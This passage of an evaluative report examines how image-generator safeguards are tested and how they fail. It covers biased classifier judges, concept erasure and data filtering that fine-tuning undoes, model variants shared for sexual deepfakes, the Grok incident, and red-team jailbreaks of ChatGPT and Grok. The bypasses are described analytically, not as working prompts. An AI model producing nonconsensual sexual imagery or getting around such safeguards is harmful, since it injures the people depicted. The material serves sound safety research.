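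The problem is less severe when a classifier guides the image generator away from nudity instead of blocking finished pictures, but the score can still be too favourable. *Training-Free Safe Text Embedding Guidance for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) used the same classifier, NudeNet, for both guidance and scoring. Its authors acknowledged the possible bias and rescored the pictures with a separate classifier. The scores changed somewhat, but the method kept its advantage over others.

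Using the same classifier to guide an image generator and score its pictures does not necessarily make a result wrong, but checking the result requires an independent judge. *Safe Few-Step Generation via Velocity Editing* (2026) mostly avoided this problem for nudity by using one detector for guidance and another for scoring. An additional test used NudeNet as the guide and two vision-language models as judges, and the safety results were similar with either guide.

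An independent judge can still give a broken image generator a high safety score. If a safeguard turns every request for nudity into an unrecognisable blur, a nudity detector will flag nothing. *ASCG* (2026) warns that researchers often measure picture quality on harmless requests and safety on sensitive ones, so they may not notice the damage. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) notes that few flags do not prove that a picture still shows the scene the user requested. Checking whether pictures match the harmless part of a sensitive request would reveal the problem.

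### Whether text judges do better

The best text judges are more accurate than any of White Circle's judges were on DALL·E 3. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared four judges' verdicts with human labels on 596 replies from text models. A classifier built for the task had a precision of 0.835 and a recall of 0.974, but the test favoured it because its developers had created this set of replies to validate it.

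The other three judges were small chat models with short instructions. Their precision ranged from 0.81 to 0.94, but their recall ranged from 0.65 down to 0.06, which is as low as NudeNet's on the better-protected image generators. Gao did not tune the instructions, so better wording might have helped. The results still show that text judges can miss nearly all the violations in a test.

People can agree well about text. In *Reading Scene States* (2026), three annotators judged 50 written replies from a vision-language model and reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.75, compared with 0.46 to 0.57 for White Circle's nudity labels. The automated judge, GPT-4o-mini, matched the human majority on 92% of the replies, but its labels gave an attack success rate of 72%, while the majority's gave 80%.

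Text judges do much worse on difficult cases. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) gathered human labels for more than 6,000 replies to harmful requests and attacks. On a balanced selection of these, four common judges were on average only slightly more accurate than chance. For replies from one text model, a judge called JailJudge scored a harmful reply above a harmless one with a probability between 0.48 and 0.64, depending on the attack, so changing its threshold would not have helped much.

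This result does not describe ordinary use, because the researchers labelled only replies that another judge had already flagged. That removed most of the plain refusals, which are easy to recognise. White Circle's set of pictures was also difficult, because those from commercial products had already passed the products' own filters. Some of the gap between Gao's best result and White Circle's may therefore come from the difficulty of the cases rather than from a difference between text and pictures.

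Combining several text judges only partly solves the problem. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found types of requests on which the judges almost all agreed but were consistently wrong. OpenAI has one model judge each picture ten times, which has a similar limitation because it can remove random errors but not mistakes the model makes every time.

Newer text judges still disagree with one another. *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of attacks spread over several messages, scored the same replies with two recently released judges. The success rates differed by about 30% for two of the text models it tested. *ShallowDefend* (2026) found only moderate correlations between judges and warns against treating any single judge's success rate as the truth.

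Text evaluations also have problems that a better judge cannot fix. Chouldechova and colleagues looked at ten supposedly harmful requests about political activities from a published comparison of attacks. Complying would clearly have broken OpenAI's policy for only one of them. Seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. The comparison had reported a success rate of more than 80% in this category for two OpenAI models, but many of those successes were probably answers the models were allowed to give.

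## Experiments on open-weight models

A hosted image generator's failure rate is a poor guide to what people can do with downloaded weights, because they can leave out the filters and train the model further.

In *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025), Kamachee, Casper and colleagues compare two image generators released in 2022. OpenAI kept DALL·E 2 on its own servers, filtered requests and pictures, and suspended suspicious accounts. Researchers later got some sexual pictures past these safeguards, but Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that people used DALL·E 2 on a large scale to make intimate pictures of particular individuals. Stability AI let anyone download Stable Diffusion 1.0, with a licence, a user agreement and a classifier for sexual content. Users could switch off the classifier, and the company had no practical way to enforce its terms on private computers. Models derived from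 Stable Diffusion 1 became leading tools for making nonconsensual intimate imagery. Open weights were only part of the reason, because Stability AI had also trained the model on web data that contained pornography, while OpenAI had filtered its training data.

### Attempts and adaptation

Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, express the difference between hosted and downloaded models in terms of the time an attacker needs. A model is secure against a particular attacker if

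t₁ + t₂ · Q ≥ t_max

where t₁ is the time it takes to adapt the model, t₂ the time to make and check one picture, and Q the number of pictures the attacker has to make for a 95% chance of at least one success. The developer chooses t_max, which could be 20 years.

Users of a hosted product usually cannot adapt the model, so t₁ is zero and the developer's task is to make Q very large. With open weights, a large Q is not enough, because fine-tuning can reduce it. If a model produces a prohibited picture on 0.1% of attempts, an attacker needs 2,995 attempts for a 95% chance of success. If fine-tuning raises the rate to 30%, nine attempts are enough. Creţu and colleagues argue that adapting a secure open-weight model should take about as much effort as training a new one, but existing kinds of fine-tuning take far less.

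Filtering the training data and erasing a concept from a finished model are safeguards meant to work inside the weights. A proper test of either checks whether it remains effective after further training.

### Filtering the training data

A model may still be able to produce CSAM after known CSAM is removed from its training data. Image generators can combine things that appear only separately in their training data, so a model trained on pictures of children and on adult pornography may be able to combine the two. The nonprofits Thorn and All Tech Is Human therefore recommend removing depictions of children from any dataset that includes adult sexual content. OpenAI, Meta and Google are among the companies that have pledged to follow their recommendations.

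Creţu and colleagues tested whether developers can do this and whether it works. They compared more than 20 automated ways of finding children in captioned pictures. The best one combined a vision-language model with a long list of words to look for in captions. On a labelled sample of pictures of people from CC3M, a public dataset, it flagged 93.9% of those that showed a child and 35% of those that did not.

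CC3M has about 2.27 million pictures. An estimated 41.9% show people, and 16.9% of those show a child, so the number of pictures of children that the detector would miss is about

2,267,817 × 0.419 × 0.169 × (1 − 0.939) ≈ 9,800

The filter also removed about three harmless pictures for every picture of a child. On LAION-Face, a set of 34.3 million pictures with faces, the same method found only 87.3% of the children and left about 519,000 pictures of children in the set. Another method found 92.4%, but the researchers estimated that running it on the whole set would have taken 11,920 days and cost $23,400.

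### A lawful proxy

The researchers could not legally or ethically generate CSAM to see whether the filter had worked, so they used "child wearing glasses" as a proxy. They filtered children out of the training data but left in glasses, which stood in for sexual content. If a filtered model could still draw a child wearing glasses, it had kept or regained the ability to combine the two.

They trained image generators from scratch on each dataset, with and without the filter, and kept everything else as similar as possible. They then tried to produce the missing concept with ordinary requests, an automated search for better requests, and fine-tuning on the concept. People recruited online rated how confident they were that each picture showed a child wearing glasses, and an attempt counted as a success if a rater was at least slightly confident. The table gives the number of attempts needed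 for a 95% chance of success and the average age that raters saw in the successful pictures.

| Model and test | Attempts, CC3M | Attempts, LAION-Face | Average age, CC3M | Average age, LAION-Face |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, ordinary requests | Baseline | Baseline | 7.6 | 7.4 |
| Filtered, ordinary requests | 12 | 9 | 15.0 | 15.4 |
| Filtered, automated search | 9 | 7 | 14.6 | 13.9 |
| Filtered, then fine-tuned | One more than baseline | Same as baseline | 11.3 | 9.9 |

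Filtering lowered raters' confidence in the pictures by more than two points on a seven-point scale, and the people in the successful pictures looked much older. But 12 attempts is very few when a picture takes seconds to make. Fine-tuning removed most of the remaining difficulty, though not all of the difference in age.

The researchers also adapted the models to generate pictures of three child actors who had become known after the datasets were collected, and found no significant difference between filtered and unfiltered models. This test was small, with ten pictures per child from each model and five raters from the researchers' own circle, so it could have missed a moderate effect.

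A perfect detector would not have solved the problem either. To simulate perfect filtering, the researchers chose a Pokémon character that first appeared after Stable Diffusion 1.4 had been trained, so the training data could not have included it. None of their requests to the original model produced the character. After fine-tuning, 87 of 100 pictures showed it wearing glasses. The experiment shows that fine-tuning can add a concept absent from the original training data, although one of the researchers judged the pictures, and a cartoon animal is very different from the material of concern.

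The main uncertainty is how well the proxy represents CSAM. Glasses are a small addition to a face, whereas CSAM may involve bodies and poses and may not show a face. A model that easily combines children with glasses might be less able to produce the illegal combination, but nobody can lawfully test this. The study also removed only one half of the combination, so it did not measure how difficult an attacker's task would be if a developer filtered out both children and sexual content.

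The models were also small by commercial standards. Creţu and colleagues expect filtering to work less well on datasets of billions of pictures, because more pictures of children would slip through. Better detectors might still make direct requests fail. *Child Safety Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* (Kale, Portnoff and colleagues, 2026) cites research suggesting that a model needs a certain number of examples before it can combine concepts, and lists the effect of incomplete filtering as an open problem.

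### What users did with a filtered model

Creţu and colleagues conclude that current filtering gives open-weight models no protection. That is fair when someone is willing to fine-tune the model, but many people may not be. Stability AI provided a rough test in November 2022, when it released Stable Diffusion 2.0 after filtering adult content from the training data.

On Civitai, a popular site for sharing fine-tuned versions of image generators, Kamachee and colleagues counted 37,075 sexual variants of Stable Diffusion 1 but only 186 of Stable Diffusion 2. They counted 19,015 of SDXL, a later model whose developers did not report whether they had filtered its data.

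The raw counts exaggerate the effect of filtering because Stable Diffusion 2 was unpopular for other purposes too. Users complained, for example, that it was bad at drawing celebrities. Stable Diffusion 1 had about 49 sexual variants for every 100 others, compared with about 20 for Stable Diffusion 2 and 69 for SDXL. That ratio fell by about 60% and then rose again.

These figures fit the idea that filtering discourages casual misuse, although changes in the models' design may also have contributed. They do not show that people made fewer abusive pictures overall, since anyone dissatisfied with the new model could go back to the old one.

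### Erasing a concept after training

Filtering requires training a new model, which is expensive, whereas concept erasure changes an existing one. Some erasure methods train the model to replace the unwanted concept with a broader one, so that a request for "grumpy cat" produces an ordinary cat. Others disable the parts of the network that respond most strongly to the concept. According to *Mass Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models with Concept Hierarchy* (2026), most methods need a separate fine-tuned module for each concept, which becomes impractical when there are many concepts to erase.

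*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways erasure could work. Erasure might make the model less likely to generate the concept at all, or it might interfere with the internal process by which a request guides the picture. In the second case, the model could retain much of what it learned. Lu and colleagues therefore recommend several independent tests, including attacks, probes of the network and checks of what the model draws instead. They also found a tension between limiting side effects and resisting attacks.

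*Erased or Dormant?* (2025) tested two well-known erasure methods, Unified Concept Editing and Erased Stable Diffusion. After light fine-tuning, the erased concepts came back with high visual fidelity. The researchers concluded that such methods often change only the model's surface behaviour. Erasure can also fail without fine-tuning. In *Weeding Out Bad Seeds*, changing the starting noise was enough to bring back unwanted content.

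Some newer erasure methods last longer. Kamachee and colleagues cite one from 2025 that withstood up to 2,500 steps (adjustments of the weights) of fine-tuning on sexual pictures, while the model could still learn from harmless ones. The fine-tuning in the study of child filtering ran for twice as many steps, although the models and pictures were different. Researchers who claim that erasure is durable therefore need to state how much fine-tuning they tested.

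Kale and colleagues point out that methods for making a model resist harmful fine-tuning often have to train on the task they are meant to block. For CSAM, the law restricts access to the images this would require. Existing erasure methods also offer only probabilistic guarantees. Retraining the model from scratch on clean data would be more reliable but is usually too expensive.

### What people share

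Surveys of model-sharing sites show how people use these models outside the laboratory. Most shared variants are LoRAs, small add-on files that change the images a larger model produces. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found 34,439 variants on Civitai with the tag "Celebrity", downloaded almost 15 million times since November 2022. The targets included Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers. In a closer study of about 2,080 variants designed to imitate real people, 96% targeted women.

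The Oxford Internet Institute researchers did not generate any pictures, so they could not measure how many variants were used for sexual images. Civitai's rules at the time banned sexual depictions of real people, which gave uploaders a reason to hide that purpose. Even so, 14.5% of the "Celebrity" variants had the tag "sexy". Download counts also don't show how many pictures people made, because one download can lead to thousands of pictures or none.

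*Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026) searched eight sites for model variants that openly advertised something the sites' rules prohibit or restrict. It found 23,947, counting copies and different versions separately. About 76% offered sexual content and 38% copied protected characters or other intellectual property, and some did both. The total includes anything that at least one site restricts, so it does not show how many of the models are illegal. An AI model sorted the variants, and about 88% of its labels were correct in a check by human experts.

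Wang and colleagues also compared 170 of these variants with 18 of the models they came from, using requests from the T2ISafety benchmark. An AI judge scored harmfulness from 1 to 5. The original models averaged 3.07, while the variants scored between 3.42 and 3.49 on the harms they advertised. The original models' average seems to cover all the requests, not just those for the advertised harms, so this may explain some of the difference. The original models' score is still high, so many users would not need a special variant.

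Variants often remain available after one site removes them. In Wang and colleagues' survey, about 12% of variants were still accessible after the site where they first appeared had banned them. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) found that nearly all the sexual variants shared on 4chan were on a single archive site. The original hosts had deleted 63% of the archived variants at least once.

In May 2025, under pressure from payment companies and new regulations, Civitai banned model variants that imitate real people. Users then re-uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, another large site for sharing models, according to press reports cited by Kamachee and colleagues. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) found that sharing of such tools on 4chan rose briefly about two months after the ban. The ban may have moved some of the activity elsewhere, although the timing alone does not prove this.

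The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British child-protection charity, counts abusive pictures rather than models. In 2025, it assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as realistic depictions of child sexual abuse, according to its *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026). IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* notes that the number of videos rose from 13 in 2024 to 3,443 in 2025, when open video generators became much more widely available. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that the charity found 6,310 AI-generated images in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025.

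These counts depend partly on where the charity's analysts look and what the public reports. They are also not broken down by image generator, so they cannot show how much of the material came from open-weight models.

### Tests before an open release

Black Forest Labs has published more about its testing than most developers of open-weight models. Its *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) describes how the company filtered pornography and known CSAM from the training data of FLUX.2 and then fine-tuned the models to suppress certain concepts. Before each of five releases, an outside company, Cinder, tried to make the models produce intimate pictures of real people and sexual pictures of minors. The tests used about 3,800 requests, some with uploaded photographs, and people classified the results.

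Among other omissions, OpenAI's cards for Images 2.0 and 2.5 report no testing by an outside company before release. Cinder also tested competing open-weight models, which had more than ten times as many failures as the FLUX.2 models. Fine-tuning had reduced the FLUX.2 models' failures by 77% to 98% compared with earlier versions.

However, Black Forest Labs reports these results only as comparisons and does not give the failure rates. The company says the tests informed its decision to release the models, but it does not name a failure rate that would have prevented the release.

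The most important omission is fine-tuning. Black Forest Labs acknowledges that the tests could not directly measure how well the safeguards resist modification. It expects its safeguards to be harder to remove than those of other models, but gives no experimental result to support this. Such a result would be useful because, in the experiments on filtering and erasure, safeguards sometimes weakened considerably after modest further training.

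The company also reports that ordinary moderation can almost eliminate the remaining failures, but whoever runs the model has to apply it. Its licences for the most capable versions require filters. The smallest models have a more permissive licence, and NVIDIA's page on one of them, *flux.2-klein-4b*, advises users to add their own content filters, abuse monitoring and access controls.

Developers of open video generators disclose much less. Kamachee and colleagues examined the documentation for ten popular model families and wrote to all their developers. Only two reported anything about filtering sexual content from training data, one of them in a brief email. Two mentioned testing whether the model could produce such content, and none mentioned repeating the test after fine-tuning. Some may have done more than they reported, and the researchers read only documents in English.

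### Whether to release the weights

Much of the independent evidence about image generators, including results from T2ISafety and T2I-RiskyPrompt, exists because the models' weights are public. Outsiders can also repair open-weight models, as Li and colleagues did when they used concept erasure to improve Stable Diffusion 1.5's safety score. With a hosted product, outsiders can usually only send requests and look at the results. Kamachee and colleagues add that open models help prevent a few companies from controlling the technology.

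A developer cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it, even if a weakness comes to light. Black Forest Labs accepts this, though it supports open release. The operator of a hosted service can fix a flaw for all users at once, but a repaired open-weight model is only one more version, and people who want the unsafe one can keep it.

The history of LAION-5B, a public dataset used to train Stable Diffusion, supports both sides of the debate over openness. In December 2023, outside researchers found child sexual abuse material in it, which they could hardly have done if the dataset had been secret. The organisation behind it released a cleaned version in August 2024, but widely used models already trained on the original remained in circulation.

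Hawkins and colleagues have some evidence against the argument, which supporters of open release can make, that one more model adds little harm when many unsafe ones are already available. Uploads of "Celebrity" variants to Civitai jumped in August 2024, the month Black Forest Labs released the first FLUX models. Hawkins and colleagues found that 29% of the FLUX variants they examined imitated real people, compared with 7% for Stable Diffusion. Better models seem to attract new misuse even when older ones are free, although other changes at the time could also have contributed. These figures concern the first FLUX models, not FLUX.2, which has additional safeguards.

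Kamachee and colleagues also argue that small obstacles matter, because many of the people who make intimate deepfakes are teenagers with little technical skill. They compare this with online piracy, where one study found that removing links to pirated material from search results increased legal sales by 11% to 14%. The comparison works less well for organised groups, in which one skilled person can prepare a model variant for everyone else.

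As a middle course between fully closed and fully open release, a developer can first offer the model through its own servers, allow limited fine-tuning there, and release the weights only after studying how people misuse it. This would preserve most of the research benefits of openness while giving the developer a chance to find serious problems before they become permanent. Small companies and universities may struggle to afford it.

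### Open-weight text models

Users can strip the safeguards from open-weight text models too, and testing these models under harmful fine-tuning is not yet standard either. Kamachee and colleagues found limited precedent for such tests, though they cite a developer that has run them (Wallace and colleagues, 2025). They found no such tests among the ten video generators, and Black Forest Labs reports none for FLUX.2.

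Filtering training data may also work better for text than for images. *Deep Ignorance*, a 2025 study cited by Kamachee and colleagues, reported that filtering can build tamper-resistant safeguards into open-weight language models. The Pokémon experiment had the opposite result for images. One possible reason is that dangerous text often depends on extensive technical knowledge, while an image generator may need only a modest number of examples to learn what something looks like. The two studies used different models, concepts and amounts of training, so a direct comparison would need an experiment designed for both text and images.

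## Failures observed in products on the market

xAI ran Grok on its own servers, so it had all the control that the developer of an open-weight model gives up. Yet Grok posted more than 4.4 million pictures on the social network X between December 31, 2025 and January 8, 2026. At least 1.8 million of them were probably sexualised pictures of women, as Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) of the New York Times estimated in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*.

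### How the flood began

The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada investigated X and xAI, which belong to the same group of companies, under PIPEDA, Canada's privacy law for businesses. *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026) gives the history of Grok's image editing. From about April 2025, users could ask Grok's public account on X to edit pictures. In July, xAI introduced a new model, Grok Imagine, that preserved faces better in edited photographs. On December 23 and 24, it added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X, including those that other people had posted.

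The button opened Grok's website, where the user could make the edit in private, but most of the abuse that alarmed regulators happened through Grok's public account. A user could reply to a stranger's photograph with a request, and Grok would post the edited picture publicly in the same thread. For *Grok Unleashed*, Bouchaud (2026) of the European nonprofit AI Forensics collected 50,000 posts that mentioned the account. About 95% were replies, and nearly all of those came from someone other than the original poster, though many were questions rather than requests for pictures.

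On December 28, Grok's account apologised for a sexualised picture of two young girls, and both companies began to investigate. Three days later, Musk shared a picture that Grok had made of him in a bikini, and interest rose sharply. Grok posted about 14 times as many pictures in the next nine days as in the previous nine.

### Estimates of its size

Three groups sampled Grok's public pictures and used AI models to sort them. The third was the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that researches online abuse.

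| Estimate | Pictures examined | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 20,000 from December 25 to January 1 | People in minimal attire | 53% |
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 from January 1 to 7 | Sexualised pictures of women | At least 41% |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 20,000 from December 29 to January 8 | Anyone in a sexual position, in revealing clothing or covered in suggestive fluid | 65% |

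Bouchaud used Google's Gemini to judge the pictures and checked 100 of them by hand. Conger and colleagues used one model to find women and another to recognise sexual content, then checked a selection themselves. The second model was apparently OpenAI's moderation model, since their newspaper article links to it. In Jin and colleagues' tests, which covered many more kinds of harm, that model missed nearly all the harmful pictures, so Conger and colleagues' estimate could be well below the true number.

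The Center's sample contained 12,995 sexualised pictures, which it scaled up to about 3 million out of a total of 4.6 million, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. If a random sample of n pictures contains a share p, the 95% margin of error is roughly

1.96 · √(p(1 − p) / n)

The Center's estimate of 3 million pictures has a margin of sampling error of 0.66 percentage points, or about 30,000 pictures either way. The estimate for children is less precise. The sample had 101 sexualised pictures of people who appeared to be children, which the Center scaled up to about 23,000. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

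The definition of a sexualized image affects the figure of 3 million more than sampling error does. Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* notes that the Center did not look at the original photographs or the requests, or try to determine consent. Its count would have included Musk's picture of himself in a bikini. The figure therefore includes some pictures that their subjects wanted, and nobody knows how many.

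The companies could give regulators much less information. X told the Canadian commissioner that by March 6 it had removed 126 posts after reports from users in Canada. xAI said it had no reliable way to count the harmful pictures made in Grok's separate app and website. User reports are a poor substitute for such a count. Removal was also slow. According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, 29% of the sexualised pictures of children in the Center's sample were still accessible on January 15.

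### Restrictions and retests

A post on Grok's account soon promised urgent fixes for "lapses in safeguards", as Fatimah (2026) reported in *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images*. On January 8, xAI limited image generation through the account to paying users. It told the Canadian commissioner that it had also blocked requests to the account for sexualised deepfakes that day, and had extended the block to the app and website on January 14.

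X then announced that Grok's account would no longer edit real people into revealing clothing such as bikinis. According to Futurism, the companies also promised to stop users from generating such pictures where they are illegal. A week later, Conger and colleagues reported that the account ignored most requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. They also found that the app and website still let users make sexual content in private, which is hard to reconcile with xAI's description of its block.

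The restrictions on the public account clearly had some effect. In *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), AI Forensics reports that the share of Grok's pictures showing people in minimal attire fell from about half to less than 10% by January 13 and 14. But verified users accounted for 22% of the pictures before the limit and virtually all of them afterwards. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from a smaller and different group of users rather than from better filters.

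Nine Reuters reporters tested the filters more directly by sending Grok requests after the new limits were introduced (*Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images*, 2026). According to the security company Malwarebytes, Grok produced sexualised pictures for 45 of 55 requests in the first round and 29 of 43 in a second round five days later. In 31 of the 45 cases, the reporters had told Grok that the person was vulnerable or would be humiliated.

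The success rate fell from 82% to 67%, but if the requests were independent, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about one time in ten. Reuters also tried similar requests on ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama, and all three refused, according to the Ukrainian outlet dev.ua. Although the test was small, it shows that other companies' products could recognise and refuse such requests.

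In June 2026, WIRED found that Grok still hosted explicit fake pictures of famous women. xAI removed the links WIRED had found, according to International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026). The discovery shows that xAI had failed to find and delete this material itself, but it is weaker evidence about the filters on new requests, because a picture can stay online long after someone makes it.

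### Findings and allegations

Canada's privacy commissioner concluded in June 2026 that X and xAI had broken privacy law. The companies had no valid consent to use people's photographs for sexualised deepfakes, and they had released the editing feature without properly assessing its risks or building robust safeguards. X said its measures had cut "unwanted sexual content violations" by about half, but the commissioner said it was unclear what total had been halved.

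Canada's privacy commissioner recommended suspending Grok Imagine until the companies could show that their safeguards worked. They disagreed with his conclusions and declined, but promised quarterly reports and independent audits. Canadian law does not let him order them to comply, according to his office's *Privacy Commissioner of Canada investigation into the Grok chatbot and sexualized deepfakes* (2026). Privacy International's *Collateral Damage* reports that the European Commission is also investigating whether X assessed the risks properly before release.

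On November 23, 2026, Virginia and Oregon filed consumer-protection suits against SpaceX, which had acquired xAI in February, and several related companies. Virginia alleges that SpaceX promoted its products as safe while failing to stop Grok from sexualising people without their consent (Office of the Attorney General of Virginia, *Attorneys General Jones and Rayfield File Suit Against SpaceX*). It also claims that the companies removed standard safeguards to attract users. "Weak safeguards were not a failure but a feature," the state's attorney general wrote (quoted in OPB, *Sexual images from Elon Musk’s AI chatbot harmed consumers*, 2026). The courts have not yet tested these allegations.

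The company replied that people who tried to make sexual material of children had deliberately broken its terms and worked "aggressively to circumvent our safeguards". It said it had acted promptly and that Grok's safeguards are meant to block any request for explicit pictures of minors or real people (Dupré, 2026, *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*). The reply concerns explicit pictures, but the estimates of Grok's output also counted pictures of adults in swimwear and underwear.

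The attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon had earlier joined more than 30 others in a letter to xAI. Among other things, they asked the company to let X users decide whether Grok could edit their content, according to the Office of the Attorney General of Maryland's *Attorney General Brown Demands Action from xAI*. This setting would give the software some information about consent, but it would not protect someone whose photograph another person had saved and uploaded again.

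### What testing before release would have caught

X and xAI told the Canadian commissioner that "adversarial users" had used innocent-sounding words to get around the safeguards. AI Forensics disputes this, reporting that users made the pictures with simple, direct requests and didn't need to get around anything. Each account may be true of some requests, but neither includes a count of the disguised ones.

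Plain requests often worked because of what xAI's rules allowed. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* (2026) reports that the rules banned pornographic depictions of people, and that Grok typically refused to make nude pictures but agreed to put people in revealing clothes. X later banned such edits, changing the policy as well as the filter. *SpaceX Listed Grok’s ‘Spicy’ Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing* reports that SpaceX warned investors that this mode, which has fewer safety filters, could bring regulatory scrutiny and harm the company's reputation. The company therefore knew it was offering a less filtered product, although this does not prove that it intended the abuse.

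A very small test would have shown how Grok handled plain requests. If it complied with 80% of them, the chance of it refusing ten in a row was about one in ten million (0.2¹⁰). Even if it complied with only 25%, ten requests would have had a 94% chance of producing at least one of the requested pictures. Testers would not have needed an automated search like RISE, which White Circle used to find rarer failures in better-protected products.

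In a safety test, an output counts as a failure only if the rules prohibit it. If xAI's testers had applied a rule that allowed swimwear, they could have recorded a pass when Grok edited a stranger's photograph to show them in a bikini. To prevent Grok from producing so many of these images, xAI would have had to consider the person in the photograph when it wrote the rule, and delay the feature if Grok complied with such requests.

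Testing the model alone would also have missed part of the danger. xAI assessed Grok's privacy risks but did not separately assess its public account, because it considered the account only another way to reach the same services. The Canadian commissioner disagreed because the account's pictures appeared in public threads. xAI had also rated the occasional generation of sexualised deepfakes as a low risk, and did not consider that many users might make them. X's own assessment covered an older image model, and X did not update the assessment to include Grok Imagine until March 2026.

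xAI may have had ample warning from real use. AI Forensics reports that after xAI introduced "Spicy" mode in August 2025, users increasingly asked the account to undress people. The City of Baltimore, which sued the companies in March, alleges in its *Complaint* (2026) that intimate pictures made without consent seemed to increase after Grok's image tools became free in August, then surged after an update in November. If so, xAI could have learned of the problem by sampling its output before it added the button.

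### Failures found by a security firm

Outsiders have found failures in ChatGPT as well. In June 2026, the BBC reported that researchers at Mindgard, a British red-teaming company, had sent ChatGPT an innocent-looking request and received gory and sexualised pictures of invented adults. BBC journalists reviewed some of the pictures. Mindgard said it had reported the problem to OpenAI in May but received only an automated reply.

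After the BBC contacted OpenAI, the company said it had added safeguards against that type of request, but Mindgard said that small changes to the wording still produced troubling pictures. Mindgard had previously found a way to make nude fakes of real people. OpenAI said it had fixed that problem, but the researchers showed the BBC a new picture made by another method. The BBC's journalists could confirm that the pictures existed, but without a count of attempts, nobody could tell how common the failure was.

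In July, Mindgard told the news site Axios that the same technique worked on Grok and supplied a video of it. Grok repeatedly refused when Axios tried the request, and Mindgard said that repeated attempts could eventually succeed, according to Axios's *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images*. The two results are compatible, because a video of one success could have come after any number of failed attempts. SpaceX did not respond to Axios's request for comment.

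Mindgard has a commercial interest in publicising failures because it offers the kind of testing that finds them. This affects which results reach the public, since a security company gains little attention by announcing that a product refused every request. The pictures are still real, and OpenAI changed its safeguards in response to the ChatGPT case. Malwarebytes, which summarised the Reuters test, also sells security products, but Reuters collected the results.

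Campaign groups have their own interests. AI Forensics used its Grok findings to argue for stricter European rules, and Musk sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate in 2023 over its research on hate speech on X. A court dismissed the suit, but an appeal was pending in January 2026. The New York Times used different methods and reached a similar conclusion about Grok, so bias is unlikely to explain the main result.

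### From incidents to rates

An incident proves that a failure is possible, and a large enough sample of pictures can show its scale. Calculating the failure rate also requires the number of requests. Grok could have produced three million sexualised pictures by granting 90% of 3.3 million requests or 10% of 30 million. Its filters would be much better in the second case, but it would do as much harm. None of the three estimates includes the number of requests that Grok refused.

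Reuters reported the total number of requests in its test, but its reporters chose them to probe one weakness. The 82% success rate in the first round applies only to those requests and cannot be compared with the failure rates that OpenAI publishes.

Some harmful edits may be missing from both kinds of evidence. AI Forensics gives the example of removing a Muslim woman's hijab from a photograph, which can violate her dignity even though the result is not sexually explicit. A nudity detector would not flag the edited picture, and a person who saw only that picture would see nothing wrong. Testers would have to compare it with the original and know what the change meant to her.

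Outsiders could count Grok's pictures because its account posted them on X. Pictures made in ChatGPT, Gemini or Grok's own app normally stay private unless the user shares them, so only the companies can measure how often those products fail in ordinary use. The refusals Reuters recorded when it tested rival products are therefore stronger evidence of safety than the absence of a similarly large number of public pictures from another company.

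## Legal limits and harm to testers

An image generator that fails a test for CSAM may produce a picture that nobody on the team can lawfully possess. If the Reuters reporters who tested Grok had tried to make it produce CSAM, each success could have been a crime. Chatbot testers, by contrast, can usually keep the harmful text from a failed test, show it to colleagues and score it again later.

Good intentions do not necessarily protect testers from prosecution. In November 2025, a British minister told the House of Lords that testers could be prosecuted if they created illegal images during testing, according to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025). The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI imagery getting more ‘extreme’ as IWF welcomes new rules* (2025) warns that even making such an image inadvertently could be an offence. *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial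 Intelligence Providers* (2026) explains that Germany penalises generating CSAM as well as possessing and distributing it.

### What US law prohibits

In the United States, the law depends heavily on whether a picture shows a real child. In the 1980s, the Supreme Court ruled that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, does not cover records of actual abuse, because of the harm to the children in them. In an interview with Hendrix (2026), *The Policy Implications of Grok's 'Mass Digital Undressing Spree'*, Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford University, described how the law treats altered and invented pictures.

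Using a computer to turn a picture of a real, identifiable child into CSAM has been a federal crime for about 30 years. The results are usually called "morphed" images, and the child may be a known abuse victim, a young actor or someone the offender knows (Pfefferkorn, 2025, *Addressing AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*). Most appeals courts that have considered morphed images have found that the First Amendment does not protect them, because the child suffers distress and a loss of privacy even without physical abuse.

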